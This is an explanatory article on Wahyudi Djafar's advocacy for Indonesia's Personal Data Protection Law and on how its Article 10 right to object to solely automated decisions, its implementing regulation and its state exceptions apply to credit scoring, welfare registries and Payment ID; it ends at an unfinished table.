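# Wahyudi Djafar on profiling and automated decision-making under Indonesian data protection law

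## Wahyudi Djafar and Indonesia's data protection law

Wahyudi Djafar is an Indonesian human rights lawyer and researcher who campaigned for Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection (the PDP Law), Indonesia's first general data protection statute. Much of the law follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 10 gives people a right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, which is the electronic evaluation of a person's traits, such as finances, health, behaviour or location. A typical case would be a lender's software rejecting a loan application that no employee has reviewed.

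Djafar made his career at the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM), a human rights organisation in Jakarta. Devex's directory entry, *Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM)*, dates its founding to August 1993 and gives its main aim as promoting civil and political rights. The biography beside Djafar's talk for the Goethe-Institut, *Data Regulation Legislation in Indonesia*, describes him as a researcher and deputy director of research who works on privacy, freedom of expression and security sector reform. He had also handled many judicial reviews on human rights questions in the Constitutional Court, which can test statutes against the constitution. His interests extended beyond data protection. For example, Garuda's *Wahyudi Djafar* page, part of an Indonesian research index, lists a 2021 article on legal limits to peaceful assembly that he wrote with Mirza Satria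 Buana and Ellisa Vikalista.

He became ELSAM's executive director sometime between August 2020, when he was still deputy director of research, and July 2021. Wahyu Wagiman held the post in May 2019, when he gave the interview in FORUM-ASIA's *We need to listen to and learn from those involved* (2019). Djafar was still executive director in March 2024, when the Faculty of Philosophy at Gadjah Mada University (UGM) in Yogyakarta listed him as a speaker at a discussion of rules for artificial intelligence.

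### What a data protection law does

A data protection law sets conditions on the handling of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Hospitals, banks and tax offices cannot work without such data, so the law lets them use it but sets out what they may do with it and what they owe to the people concerned. The person the data is about is called the data subject. The controller is the company, public body or person that decides why and how to process the data. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting and storing it to analysing, sharing and deleting it. A firm that handles data on a controller's instructions, such as a hosting company, is a processor.

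A leak in October 2021 shows the terms at work, and Djafar used it to explain them. A seller on RaidForums, an online forum, had offered two files of complaints made to the Indonesian Child Protection Commission (KPAI), a state body. According to VOI's *Data At KPAI Is Tampered With, ELSAM Asks For The PDP Bill*, from an Indonesian news site that quoted Djafar often in these years, the sample contained 13 kinds of personal data, among them names, identity numbers, addresses, religion and gender. The people in those files were the data subjects and the commission was the controller. Djafar listed six duties that it therefore had:

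- to take responsibility for complying with the rules;
- to keep the processing secure;
- to record what it did with the data;
- to keep the data confidential;
- to notify people of a breach;
- to assess the impact of its processing on data protection.

Wahyudi Djafar's example was a public body. The six duties apply whether or not an organisation makes money from data, so a state agency that holds a database has the same duties as a shop or a lender.

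He also used the case to point out a difficulty with consent. The bill then before parliament classed children's data as sensitive, which meant that in principle it could be processed only under certain conditions, such as the data subject's explicit consent. Djafar argued that children in the care of parents or guardians may be unable to give that consent, while schools have to process their data every day. He wanted special rules that started from the rights of the child. The difficulty also shows that data protection in general cannot rely on consent alone.

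The bill's principles were more general. Johnny G. Plate, then minister of communication and information technology, set out five of them in August 2020. Controllers should collect data lawfully, openly and for limited purposes; process it accurately and only for the stated purpose; keep it secure; tell people when protection fails; and delete it once the retention period ends or, with some exceptions, when the person asks.

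### From the 2020 bill to the law in force

Work on the law began in 2016, according to ISEAS (2023), a research institute in Singapore, but President Joko Widodo did not send a bill to the House of Representatives until 24 January 2020. The December 2019 draft had 72 articles in 15 chapters. In February, the House gave the bill to Commission I, one of its standing committees. The commission met three ministers on 25 February to hear the government's explanation.

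Commission I then called in experts. The minutes of its hearing on 1 July 2020, published by the House (DPR RI, 2020), name five: Agus Sudibyo, Edmon Makarim, Sinta Dewi Rosadi, Nonot Harsono and Sih Yuliana Wahyuningtyas. Djafar was not one of them. As far as the public record shows, he influenced the bill through interviews, press statements and a coalition of campaigning groups.

That coalition was the Personal Data Protection Advocacy Coalition (KA-PDP). It was already active when the Home Ministry signed agreements that opened population data to 1,227 government and private institutions. Balairung Press, a student publication, cited the coalition's view in the dispute over the agreements. The ministry had told critics that private firms could not see all the data, but did not specify which data were off limits. In the same period, August 2019, the Jakarta Legal Aid Institute received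 thousands of complaints about misuse of personal data, some about online lenders. The institute later appeared among the coalition's members.

By March 2022 the coalition had 29 member organisations, according to VOI. They included ELSAM; journalists' associations; legal aid offices; the digital rights group SAFEnet; the anti-corruption group ICW; the election monitoring group Perludem; and Lakpesdam PBNU, an institute of Nahdlatul Ulama, the country's largest Muslim organisation. Few of these groups work mainly on data. Djafar spoke for the coalition that month and urged the House and the government to put the stalled bill back on the timetable, keep the public involved and produce a good law.

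Djafar gave three reasons to pass a general data protection law quickly. First, Indonesia's rules were scattered across sectoral laws, which left people unsure what protection they had and lowered trust in the country's handling of data. Second, the government had joined international agreements on data flows that its domestic law did not match. Third, a general law would protect Indonesian data subjects wherever their data was processed. A trade ministry could make the first two arguments, but Djafar evidently saw no conflict between them and a human rights case for the law.

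Leaks supported his argument more vividly than trade did. The KPAI files went on sale less than three months after data leaked from e-HAC, a Health Ministry app. In July 2021, in VOI's *The Law On Personal Data Protection Is Necessary And Important*, Djafar had complained that nobody produced an accountable report showing that a leak had been resolved, and he asked for an authority to oversee the law. The House finally passed the bill on 20 September 2022, while a hacker using the name Bjorka was causing what ISEAS describes as havoc.

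The law gave controllers two years to adapt. It came into full effect in October 2024, according to VOI's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework On The Verge Of Failure*. ISEAS had warned that people in power might use the law to stifle journalism. In its first test on free speech, a 2025 petition asked the Constitutional Court to review two provisions as threats to freedom of expression. The Court rejected the petition on 19 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, leaving both provisions unchanged.

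Detailed rules for applying the law came later, in Government Regulation No. 33 of 2026 (the Implementing Regulation). Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue, as Untari (2026) reported in *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*. The law also requires the President to establish a supervisory body, but the regulation to do so was still a draft in November 2026. The communications ministry described the draft as final and before the President, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026).

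### A human right and not a commodity

Djafar's view of the purpose of data protection predates the bill. In 2016 he wrote an ELSAM book with Bernhard Sumigar and Blandina Setianti that proposed a data protection policy from a human rights perspective. In 2019 he and Santoso wrote a booklet on the concepts, instruments and principles of data protection. In the Goethe-Institut talk, Djafar explained how far the bill had progressed and which concepts its drafters had considered.

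Djafar gave his clearest short statement of this view in August 2020, in VOI's *Because Personal Data Protection Cannot Be Based On A Commodity Perspective*. A year earlier, President Widodo had told parliament that data were a new kind of national wealth, more valuable than oil. Djafar rejected the comparison because oil lies under a particular territory, which makes it clear who controls it, whereas data come from individuals, so "the power is in the subject". He argued that a law based on data's value as wealth would put political and economic interests ahead of privacy.

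In practice, this limits how the state may use personal data. Djafar said that if the state collects data for social assistance, education or statistics, it may use them only for that purpose, and people must know about it. He added, "If we are not willing, this law must accommodate our refusal." The human rights view also changes when the state may limit a person's control over their data. Reporting his criticism of the bill's exceptions, VOI named necessity ("urgency" in the English text) and proportionality as the tests that a limit on a human right must meet. By contrast, a property owner whose property the state takes for public use can usually expect little more than compensation.

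The oil argument works well against the government's metaphor, but less well against people who agree that control belongs to the individual and call that control ownership. The Center for Indonesian Policy Studies (CIPS), a Jakarta think tank, wrote while the bill was before parliament that personal data remain the property of individuals, who have the right to manage them. CIPS and Djafar agree that the individual should be in charge but disagree about what kind of claim the individual has. A person can sell property and lose all say over it, whereas a human right ordinarily stays with the person through any transaction.

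The experts at the July 2020 hearing also used the language of property. Edmon Makarim told Commission I to think of personal data much like property, by asking who owns it and who holds it. He called the present situation digital imperialism because people own their data but others hold it. He gave the example of a photograph, which ordinary intellectual property thinking assigns to whoever owns the phone, although the face in it still belongs to the person photographed, who could have refused. Makarim's version of property is protective and leads to results close to those of Djafar's.

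Agus Sudibyo described a debate between those who see data as the labour of internet users and those who see it as the capital of the platforms, and he thought a fair approach would draw on both views. He argued that companies such as Google and Facebook have earned a share in the use of behavioural data because they invest heavily in gathering it. He also warned the committee that in Europe the big platforms had been the most prepared for the GDPR, while domestic firms struggled.

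The disagreement matters more for profiles than for names and addresses. A lender creates a credit score rather than receiving it from the applicant, who may not know it exists. By Sudibyo's reasoning, the lender has a good claim to the score because it paid for the data and the computing. If control belongs to the person the data describe, as Djafar holds, the lender's investment does not settle the matter. Makarim, speaking about medicine, counted a doctor's opinion on a patient's illness as the patient's personal data, even though it comes from the doctor. A profile is likewise someone else's conclusion about a person.

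Indonesians have not settled on one view since. CNN Indonesia's *Munas NU Desak Perlindungan Data Pribadi, Larang Negara Lain Akses* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a national assembly of Nahdlatul Ulama clerics treated personal data as both a matter of human dignity and a form of property, and recommended that the government bar other states from accessing citizens' data.

### How much of his record concerns automated decisions

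Very little of Djafar's commentary directly addresses profiling or automated decision-making. His statements to the press between 2020 and 2022 deal with leaks, children's data, the purposes of processing, the exceptions in the bill and the need for an authority. These are general data protection questions, and they bear on Article 10 only because it is part of the same law.

Djafar came closer to the subject of automated decision-making in 2024, when ELSAM took up the regulation of artificial intelligence. The communications ministry had issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023, but the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, acknowledged at a March 2024 discussion reported by the UGM Faculty of Philosophy that it had no legal force. Djafar wanted binding rules, and in VOI's *ELSAM Submits AI Regulation Proposal That Is More Binded To Kominfo* he pointed to the European Union's Artificial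 Intelligence Act and to bills in South Korea and Brazil. He said that ELSAM was working on the definition and scope of AI systems, how they operate, and principles other countries had developed. The setting was friendly to business, as Microsoft co-organised the event, and ELSAM and the consultancy Access Partnership estimated the potential output of generative AI in Indonesia at US$243.5 billion.

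By then, the PDP Law already contained a binding rule on automated decisions, in Article 10. Djafar did not mention it in the remarks that VOI published, which concern a new instrument for AI. His 2020 remark about refusal is closer to this rule, but it concerns people who do not want the state to use their data for some purpose at all. A person who invokes Article 10 may be content for a bank to hold the data and object only to letting software decide alone.

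## The right to object to solely automated decisions

Article 10 states the right in a single sentence and limits it to decisions that have legal effects or a significant impact on the data subject. Its second paragraph leaves the procedure to a government regulation, which the government took nearly four years to issue.

### What the article covers

The right to object under Article 10 applies only once there is a decision. A lender that calculates a credit score and files it away has profiled someone but not yet decided anything about them, so that person cannot yet object under Article 10. The decision must also come from automated processing alone, and this requirement, expressed by the Indonesian word *hanya* ("only"), causes most of the difficulty in practice. The decision may involve profiling but doesn't have to. For example, a payment app that locks every account after three wrong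 passwords makes an automated decision without evaluating anyone's finances or character.

The right applies only to decisions with a legal or significant effect, which excludes a music service's choice of the next song. A person objects by sending the controller a recorded request, electronically or on paper, but Article 10 itself does not oblige the controller to change the decision.

The law's elucidation, its official commentary, defines profiling as identifying a person electronically, including by employment history, economic condition, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. A lender would struggle to argue that credit scoring falls outside this definition, because the list includes economic condition and reliability. But the word "identifying" fits credit scoring poorly, since the lender already knows who the applicant is and wants to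 predict whether she will repay. The GDPR's definition, by contrast, expressly covers evaluation and prediction.

### How the article changed between 2020 and 2022

The bill that President Widodo sent to parliament in January 2020 had a different Article 10. The DPR's *Rancangan Undang-Undang tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020) let a person object to a decision based solely on automated processing "related to a person's profile". The elucidation listed the same traits as the later law, from employment history to movements. The article did not require the decision to have any minimum effect on the person, so on its wording a shopper could have objected to an automated choice of which shoes to show her. But it did not cover automated decisions made without a profile, such as the locked payment account.

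The House changed both points. The text in DPR (2022), from the day of the vote, covers automated decisions in general, including profiling, if they have a legal or significant effect. It also replaces the 2020 bill's "owner of personal data" with "data subject", which fits Djafar's view of data protection better than it fits the view of data as property.

Industry had objected to the 2020 version. ATSI, the association of Indonesian telecommunications operators, told Commission I on 9 July 2020 that automated profiling speeds up services, lowers costs, avoids human error and gives more accurate results. ATSI added in its slides for that hearing, *RUU Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), that handling objections would cost controllers and processors money. The benefits are plausible, but they are not reasons to reject a right to object, which leaves the automation running for everyone who does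 not object. The cost argument is more relevant, and the threshold that the House later added partly addresses it, whether or not ATSI influenced the change.

ATSI wanted much more than a threshold, proposing that the right should not apply where the person had a contract with the controller or had consented. It cited Article 22 of the GDPR as the model, but Article 22 is narrower. It requires the automated decision to be necessary for a contract, or the consent to be explicit, and in both cases the person keeps a right to human intervention. ATSI's draft required only a contract, which every telephone subscriber has. ATSI also asked the House to consider implied consent, so that activating a service would count as agreement if the operator had published its privacy policy on its website. Together, these proposals would have left very few automated decisions in the telecommunications industry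 open to objection.

Another of ATSI's amendments could have removed many profiles from the law's scope. It would have excluded data derived from personal data but not intended to identify someone directly, including pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name. An operator could then have argued that a customer's score was no longer personal data because it was stored under a code. The House did not adopt the contract and consent exceptions in Article 10.

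The financial technology association AFTECH took a milder position in its *Masukan dan Pandangan Industri Fintech atas Rancangan Undang-Undang Perlindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), which drew on comments from its members and from online lenders. AFTECH listed automated profiling among the subjects that needed more explanation or examples, and asked whether a month of identifiable purchases on an online marketplace still belonged to the shopper or had become the marketplace's data. The question shows how badly the language of ownership fits a profile, which usually starts from that kind of record.

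Neither Djafar nor ELSAM is known to have commented on the wording of Article 10. Djafar's general position is hard to reconcile with ATSI's contract exception, since he wanted the law to accommodate a person's refusal and regarded control over data as a human right, which a customer does not lose by signing a telephone contract. This is an inference from his comments on other parts of the bill, and he may have accepted exceptions that he did not discuss.

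### The difference from European law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers almost the same decisions as Article 10. It gives people a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities read this as a prohibition rather than a right to object, and the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed their reading in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A company therefore breaks the rule, even if nobody complains, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

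Article 10 of the Indonesian law does not stop a company from making a solely automated decision. The person affected has to find out that the decision was automated, know that the law allows an objection, and send one. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide that compares countries, lists both a "qualified right not to be subject to" automated decisions and a right to file an objection in its Indonesian entry. The wording of Article 10 supports only the right to object.

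Indonesian and European law may differ less than they appear to for an ordinary loan application. A European lender may also let software refuse first and bring in an employee when the applicant asks, if it can show that automation is necessary for the contract. Unlike an Indonesian lender, it has to justify the automation beforehand. The Indonesian right goes further in one respect: neither a contract nor consent cancels it, so someone who agreed to automated scoring can still object to the result.

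### What the Implementing Regulation adds

President Prabowo Subianto signed the Implementing Regulation on 16 July 2026, but The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that it circulated publicly only in late August. It was still not on the State Secretariat's website on 2 September, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *PDP Law Updates* (2026). The Jakarta law firm assumed that the circulating copy was authentic and therefore treated the regulation as validly in force. Controllers have until 16 January 2027 to comply.

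The rules on automated decisions are in Articles 93 to 95. The fullest account of them is PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules*, from a news site for the marketing industry. Article 93 repeats the right. Its explanatory notes supply the examples that AFTECH had asked for six years earlier. A legal effect is a change in someone's legal status or in their rights and obligations, as when a company terminates a contract. A significant impact is a large influence on a person's living conditions, behaviour or choices, and the notes list four cases:

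- refusal of credit;
- refusal of employment;
- different prices based on personal data;
- advertising that strongly affects vulnerable groups.

Under Article 94, a controller must have a mechanism for answering objections and must give adequate information about the technology and its consequences for the person. It must also offer an alternative that involves a human or does not rely on automated processing, but only after it has verified and accepted the objection. The law itself does not provide for this human review.

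The duty to explain may not give a rejected loan applicant the information she needs about which facts counted against her. She already knows the main consequence, and the lender could meet the requirement for information about "the technology" by stating that it uses machine learning. The GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic involved, which is closer to a reason for the decision.

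As PPC Land describes Article 95, a controller may refuse an objection only if the decision has no legal effect or significant impact and the system is very accurate, with measures to limit harm. On that reading, the article protects the objector well, because a lender cannot dismiss an objection to a refused loan by citing its error rate. But Article 93 gives no right to object to a decision without significant impact, so it is hard to see why the system's accuracy should matter. A lender's lawyer might therefore argue that accuracy alone is enough to refuse an objection, which would bring back much of what ATSI wanted. High average accuracy also doesn't show that a particular decision was right. If a lender turns down 10,000 people and is wrong about 2 per cent of them, 200 people have a good complaint.

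The regulation appears to set no deadline for answering an objection to an automated decision. PPC Land counts nine obligations with a 72-hour limit, including correcting data, granting access and stopping processing after someone withdraws consent, but answering an objection is not one of them. It is also missing from the 72-hour rights that Assegaf Hamzah & Partners list. The regulation leaves further detail on automated processing to the PDP agency, which does not exist yet. For now, an applicant who suspects that a lender used wrong information may do better to ask for a correction, which has a deadline, and then apply again.

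Withdrawing consent is a poor substitute for an objection. PPC Land notes that a person whose objection fails can still withdraw consent, but if a loan applicant did this, the lender would normally stop processing her application, when she wanted someone to look at it again.

### The impact assessment

Article 34 of the law applies before there is a decision to object to. It requires a controller to assess the effects of processing that carries a high risk for data subjects, and it lists seven kinds: automated decision-making with legal or significant effects; systematic evaluation, scoring or monitoring of people; the use of specific (sensitive) data; large-scale processing; matching or combining data sets; the use of new technology; and processing that restricts people's rights.

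The list of conditions that require an assessment does not include the word "solely", so a company that keeps an employee in the process to avoid Article 10 must still assess its scoring system. A lender usually meets several of the conditions, because the law classes personal financial data as "specific" data and the Implementing Regulation's notes give machine learning as an example of new technology.

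According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, the assessment must at least describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects and propose measures to reduce them. The controller must do this before the processing begins and revise it when the risks change. If the controller has a data protection officer (the staff member or adviser who monitors compliance), it must record that person's advice. There is no numerical threshold for "large-scale", so the controller judges it from the volume of data, the number of people, the duration and similar factors.

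So the company that stands to gain most from a scoring system also assesses it. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, pointed out that the rules on impact assessments still depend in part on the missing agency. The duty to carry out these assessments is still an advance on the 2020 bill, whose articles on controllers' duties did not include it. It is also the part of these rules closest to something Djafar said. He included impact assessment among the duties he listed after the child protection commission's leak, although he was not talking about scoring.

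### One loan application in three versions

Suppose Sari, who runs a food stall, applies through an app for a one-year loan of 10 million rupiah. The lender's software scores applicants from 0 to 100, using their bank records, past loans and phone location. The cut-off is 60, and Sari scores 54.

In the first version, the software rejects her within a minute and no employee sees the application. This meets every condition of Article 10, because the lender decided by software alone, on the basis of a profile, and the regulation's notes list refusal of credit as a significant impact. Sari can object, and if the lender accepts the objection, it must offer her a process that does not depend on the software alone. She still has no right to the loan, and an employee who looks at her stall's actual takings may approve it or may agree with the score.

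When software only recommends a rejection and an employee makes the final decision, the better reading of Article 10 is that the decision is still solely automated unless the employee actually exercises judgement. An employee with 200 applications to get through might see the number 54 and press "reject" without opening the file. Read literally, Article 10 would not apply, because a human made the decision. But any lender could then avoid the article by having an employee click a button, and the right would give applicants little protection.

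European regulators already expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it draws strongly on it. Indonesian courts are free to disagree, but Sari's lawyer could cite European law because the two laws share wording. The outcome would probably depend on the lender's records of how long employees spend on each file and how often they depart from the score. If employees have never approved an application that the software recommended rejecting, the review is not real, but it probably is if they approve one in ten.

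In the third version the lender approves the loan but uses the score to set the price. Applicants who score above 60 pay 2 per cent a month on the amount borrowed, and Sari pays 3 per cent, which costs her an extra 1.2 million rupiah over a year. The notes to the Implementing Regulation treat different prices based on personal data as a significant impact, so Sari can object here too if the software set the rate by itself. But she may not realise there is anything to object to, because a higher rate is harder to notice than a refusal. An offer of 3 per cent looks like the lender's normal price unless she happens to compare it with a neighbour's.

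The timing of notices makes this worse. PPC Land reports that if the lender bought some of its information about Sari from another company, it has 30 days from collection to tell her, and the regulation counts in working days. Sari could sign the contract and make her first payment before she learns that the lender had the data.

### Prices, jobs and advertisements

The role of consent is also hardest to settle in pricing. Those who think consent should be enough can say that a shopper who lets a store study her purchases gets discounts or other benefits in return, and that personalised prices sometimes help poorer customers. But shoppers cannot judge what prices will follow when they tick the box, or see afterwards what other people paid. Under Indonesian law, consent can make the profiling lawful, but Article 10 has no consent exception, so the customer may still object to a price that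 the profile produced.

The Implementing Regulation also restricts how companies obtain consent. PPC Land reports that agreement to data processing does not count if a company bundles it with its terms and conditions, which is close to the opposite of the implied consent that ATSI proposed. A company also may not give people worse goods, services or support because they refused, unless it needs the data to provide them. This rule concerns quality, so it is less clear whether a shop may charge higher prices to customers who refuse profiling.

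It is also doubtful that every personalised price has a significant impact. The notes list differential pricing without a minimum amount, but their general definition requires a large influence on someone's life or choices. Sari's 1.2 million rupiah probably meets that definition, while a voucher for the price of a coffee, sent to only some of a shop's customers, probably does not. The notes, like any elucidation, can explain rules but not create them, so a court would have to start from the words "significant impact" in the article.

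Hiring is a simpler case because the notes explicitly cover software that rejects job applications before anyone reads them. A rejected candidate can ask for a person to consider her application. A customer whose contract is ended automatically by a telephone company's system can also ask for a person to consider her case, because ending a contract has a legal effect.

Advertising is the most surprising item in the notes, because a person in debt who keeps seeing advertisements for expensive loans has not received anything that looks like a decision. She will also seldom know why the advertisements reached her, so her right to object is likely to matter less than the impact assessment. PPC Land expects the duty to carry out an assessment to cover much of the advertising industry's routine work, including dividing audiences into segments and finding new customers who resemble existing ones.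 Advertisers will have to assess such work before they start it, even if no one objects.

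## Exceptions for the state and algorithms in government

A person who can object to a lender's software may have no such right against a ministry's, because Article 15 of the PDP Law suspends the right to object for five purposes:

- national defence and security;
- law enforcement;
- the public interest in state administration;
- supervision of financial services, monetary policy, the payment system and financial stability, as part of state administration;
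- statistics and scientific research.

The same article suspends people's rights to have their data deleted, to withdraw consent, to restrict processing and to take their data elsewhere. They keep the rights to know who is using their data and why, to see and correct it, and to sue for compensation. They may therefore be able to find out about a government algorithm but not to contest its result.

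The first four purposes describe the work of public bodies, so a private lender could seldom rely on them. A company might rely on the fifth, but that exception weakens Article 10 only slightly, because producing statistics doesn't involve making decisions about individuals. A ministry that used a survey answer to end a family's benefits would no longer be processing the data for statistics.

### The need for a statute

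An agency can use an exception only to carry out the provisions of a statute, meaning a law that the House has passed. A city government that scored its residents for fraud risk based only on a mayor's circular could not rely on Article 15. Most agencies can name a statute behind their work, but Article 15 leaves unclear whether that statute must also justify suspending the right or only give the agency its task. Article 23 of the GDPR is stricter. It allows a state to restrict the right only through legislation that is necessary and proportionate, with specific provisions on matters such as safeguards against abuse.

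The Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) has left the exception for defence and security unchanged. Dian Leonaro Benny, a private-sector employee, challenged it in November 2022 because the law's elucidation explained the other exceptions but not this one, and he feared that controllers would use it as a pretext. He asked the judges to strike it out or, failing that, to define it as the protection of the country's sovereignty, territory and people. They rejected both requests in April 2023, in *Putusan Nomor 110/PUU-XX/2022*.

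The judges also called the public interest in state administration a "big house" that contains the other exceptions, with no visible limit as long as the state is protecting the interests of all citizens. They held that a fixed definition of defence and security would narrow that exception, and that striking out the exception would leave a gap in the law. They considered Benny's fear of abuse unfounded because an agency must be carrying out a statute and people keep the right to know who wants their data, on what legal basis and for what purpose.

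That right may help a person spot abuse, but it does not let her contest a decision. It is also odd to reject a definition because it would narrow the exception, since Benny wanted it for that purpose. The ruling covers only defence and security, but a lawyer for any ministry can quote the remark about the big house.

### Djafar's objection to the bill

Djafar had criticised the clause more than two years earlier, when it was Article 16 of the bill. He told VOI in August 2020 that its wording could cause confusion and become "rubber" in enforcement, the usual Indonesian term for a provision that officials can stretch. He recommended replacing three confusing parts, which VOI did not identify, with a single formulation of the exceptions. He said the new wording should be consistent about what counts as an exception, and that its conditions should be more detailed and "limitative", meaning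 that officials could not add to them. Abdul Kadir Karding, a member of Commission I, told VOI a day later that he also wanted detailed rules, so that the law would not be too flexible.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises. Djafar stated the first and the last, VOI supplied the second when it reported his criticism, and the third is the link that the argument needs:

1. Control over personal data is a human right.
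2. The state may limit a human right only if the limit is necessary and proportionate.
3. A vaguely worded limit cannot reliably pass those tests, because nobody can tell in advance how far it goes.
4. The wording of Article 16 was vague.

The first premise is fairly safe in Indonesian law. In Benny's case the judges traced the PDP Law to the constitution's protection of the person, so even someone who thinks of data as property can accept the premise here. The second has some support in the constitution, which allows limits on rights to protect other people's rights and to meet "just demands" of morality, religion, security and public order in a democratic society. That wording leaves room for necessity and proportionality without naming them. The judges' remark that the public interest has no visible limit supports the fourth premise, although they drew the opposite conclusion.

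The third premise is the weakest. A vague clause can work fairly if someone independent reviews each use of it. A precise exception can still be much too wide, as one for "all decisions of the tax office" would be. Djafar's preference for detail makes most sense where people have little chance of an independent review, because the wording is then almost the only restraint on officials. Indonesians are in roughly that position while the PDP agency does not exist.

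### What the House changed

The House addressed little of this objection. The first three purposes are worded the same in the law as in the bill published by DPR (2020), and the bill already had a second paragraph limiting the use of the exceptions. The law narrowed the exception for financial supervision by adding that the supervision must be part of state administration, so a private credit bureau would now struggle to present its scoring as supervision.

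The research exception became clearer but also wider. In the bill, it covered only "aggregate data" processed for statistics and research in state administration. Djafar told VOI that several parties had asked for this exception, and he wanted to know what form the aggregate data would take. The term was unclear because totals by age or occupation usually identify nobody and so need no exception, while records that still identify people are not really aggregates. The House removed the term, but it also removed the link to state administration, which opened the exception to research by universities and companies.

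The law lists exceptions to people's rights in Article 15 and exceptions to controllers' duties in Article 50, rather than using the single formulation Djafar wanted.

### The case for exceptions

The government's case is clearest in a criminal investigation. Suppose police software flags an account for possible money laundering and freezes it automatically. If the owner could object at once, the police would have to tell him about the system and its consequences, and he might warn his partners or move the rest of the money. Similarly, if the tax office explained how its software selects returns for audit, tax evaders would adjust their returns to avoid being audited.

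Tests of necessity and proportionality would accommodate these cases. The police would have to show that an objection would frustrate the investigation, and that what they stood to gain justified the harm to the owner. They could probably justify delaying his objection by a month, but not refusing him a review after they had cleared him.

The tests would also separate cases that Article 15 treats alike. In August 2025 the consumer advocate Tulus Abadi said the public was still reeling from the blocking of dormant bank accounts (Cipta, 2025, *Advocate warns Payment ID could potentially citizens' rights*). If software freezes every account that has had no transactions for some months, no particular owner is under suspicion. An owner who objects learns nothing that could help a criminal, so there is little reason to suspend the right to object.

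The two tests would meet the government's needs for investigations and set the real limit on exceptions that Djafar sought. But they would not make the exceptions predictable, because the person affected would learn how an official weighed her case only afterwards, and perhaps only in court. A better clause would list the permitted purposes precisely, as he wanted, and suspend the right to object only while an objection would defeat them. Someone outside the agency would still have to check how it used the clause.

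### The social assistance registry

The Ministry of Social Affairs has used a national registry called DTKS to decide which households can receive assistance. *Toward Algorithmic Due Process* (Hariansah and Qhistina, 2026) reports that the ministry removed about 1.8 million beneficiaries in 2024 while checking and updating the data. Many lost their place because of wrong or outdated information and had no effective way to correct it.

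The figure shows how much harm bad data can do, but not how many of the removals were decided by software. Hariansah and Qhistina also cite a rise in complaints to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor public administration, from 8,452 in 2023 to 10,846 in 2024. These cover public services in general, and most concern delays, services not provided or departures from procedure, so they are weak evidence about algorithms.

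Whether Article 10 applies depends on how a household lost its place. The decision was solely automated if software matched the registry against other records and deleted everyone who appeared to have a salary, but not if a village official visited the family and reported that it was no longer poor. If an official approved a list of thousands of names produced by software, the question is whether anyone really exercised judgement, as it is for a lender's employee. The effect is easier to establish, since losing food or cash assistance changes a poor family's living conditions.

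The ministry could invoke the public interest in state administration and easily cite a welfare statute. The Constitutional Court takes a broad view of the public interest, so this claim would probably succeed. But the ministry could hardly show that it needed to suspend the right. A mother does not obstruct an investigation by saying that the registry has confused her with a neighbour, and the ministry should want to learn of such errors.

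The ministry's best argument would be cost. If 5 per cent of the 1.8 million objected, it would have 90,000 files to review. Twenty officials, each reviewing 20 files a day, would need about a year, which seems modest for a national programme. The ministry might also worry that ineligible households would keep their benefits while it considered their objections, but it could address that by setting itself a short deadline to answer.

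Article 15 leaves the household its right to correct wrong data, but Article 50 exempts controllers from the duty to make corrections when they act for several of the same purposes, including the public interest in state administration. A household could therefore have a right to a correction that the ministry has no duty to make. Hariansah and Qhistina argue that Indonesia needs constitutional rights to an explanation, a correction and a legal challenge when the state decides by algorithm. They contrast the GDPR's protections with Indonesian law, which they say has no equivalent procedure for automated public decisions. Article 10 and the Implementing Regulation now provide part of such a procedure, but the exceptions could remove much of it in the public programmes that most concern Hariansah and Qhistina.

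They raise the same concern about the Computer Assisted Test, which the government uses to recruit civil servants and whose results candidates have often disputed. If the computer marks the answers and rejects everyone below the pass mark, Article 10 would apply, because refusal of employment is a significant impact. The government could again invoke the exception for state administration. It has a fair reason to keep future questions secret, but an official could still check whether the computer had marked a candidate's answers correctly.

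Djafar has made no known public comment on the 2024 removals or the recruitment test. His 2020 remark about social assistance concerned the purposes for which the state may use the data, and a ministry can use data for a permitted purpose and still remove a family by mistake.

### Payment ID

Bank Indonesia, the central bank, designed Payment ID to connect a person's bank accounts, cards and digital wallets through a nine-character code derived from their national identity number. The bank planned to launch it on 17 August 2025, Indonesia's Independence Day, although its original road map put first use in 2027 and full deployment in 2029. The Jakarta Post's analysis *BI cancels Payment ID rollout amid public privacy outcry* (2025) reports that the bank called off the launch after a public backlash and had published few technical details.

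Tulus Abadi, one of the critics, told Tempo in Cipta's report that the system could expose every transaction a person makes, and he suspected that its main purpose was to raise more tax. The bank denied that it would monitor individuals. Dicky Kartikoyono, who heads its payment system policy department, said that it wanted to follow the growth of the shoe industry or of hotels and restaurants, not to see who buys shoes. He added in VOI's *BI Guarantees Payment ID Does Not Spy on People's Financial Transactions* (2025) that financial institutions would need a customer's active consent to use the system to learn more about her.

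The denial describes what the bank intends to do with the system, which is less reassuring than a technical limit on what it can do. The denial is also hard to reconcile with some of the planned uses. Measuring the shoe industry does not require a code for each buyer, but two other aims, distributing social assistance and finding payments for online gambling, do require information about individuals.

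Giving someone a code is not a decision about her, and neither is linking her accounts, although the linked records could support a very detailed profile. Article 10 would matter only when someone used the system to decide something:

| Possible use | Solely automated decision? | Likely exception |
|---|---|---|
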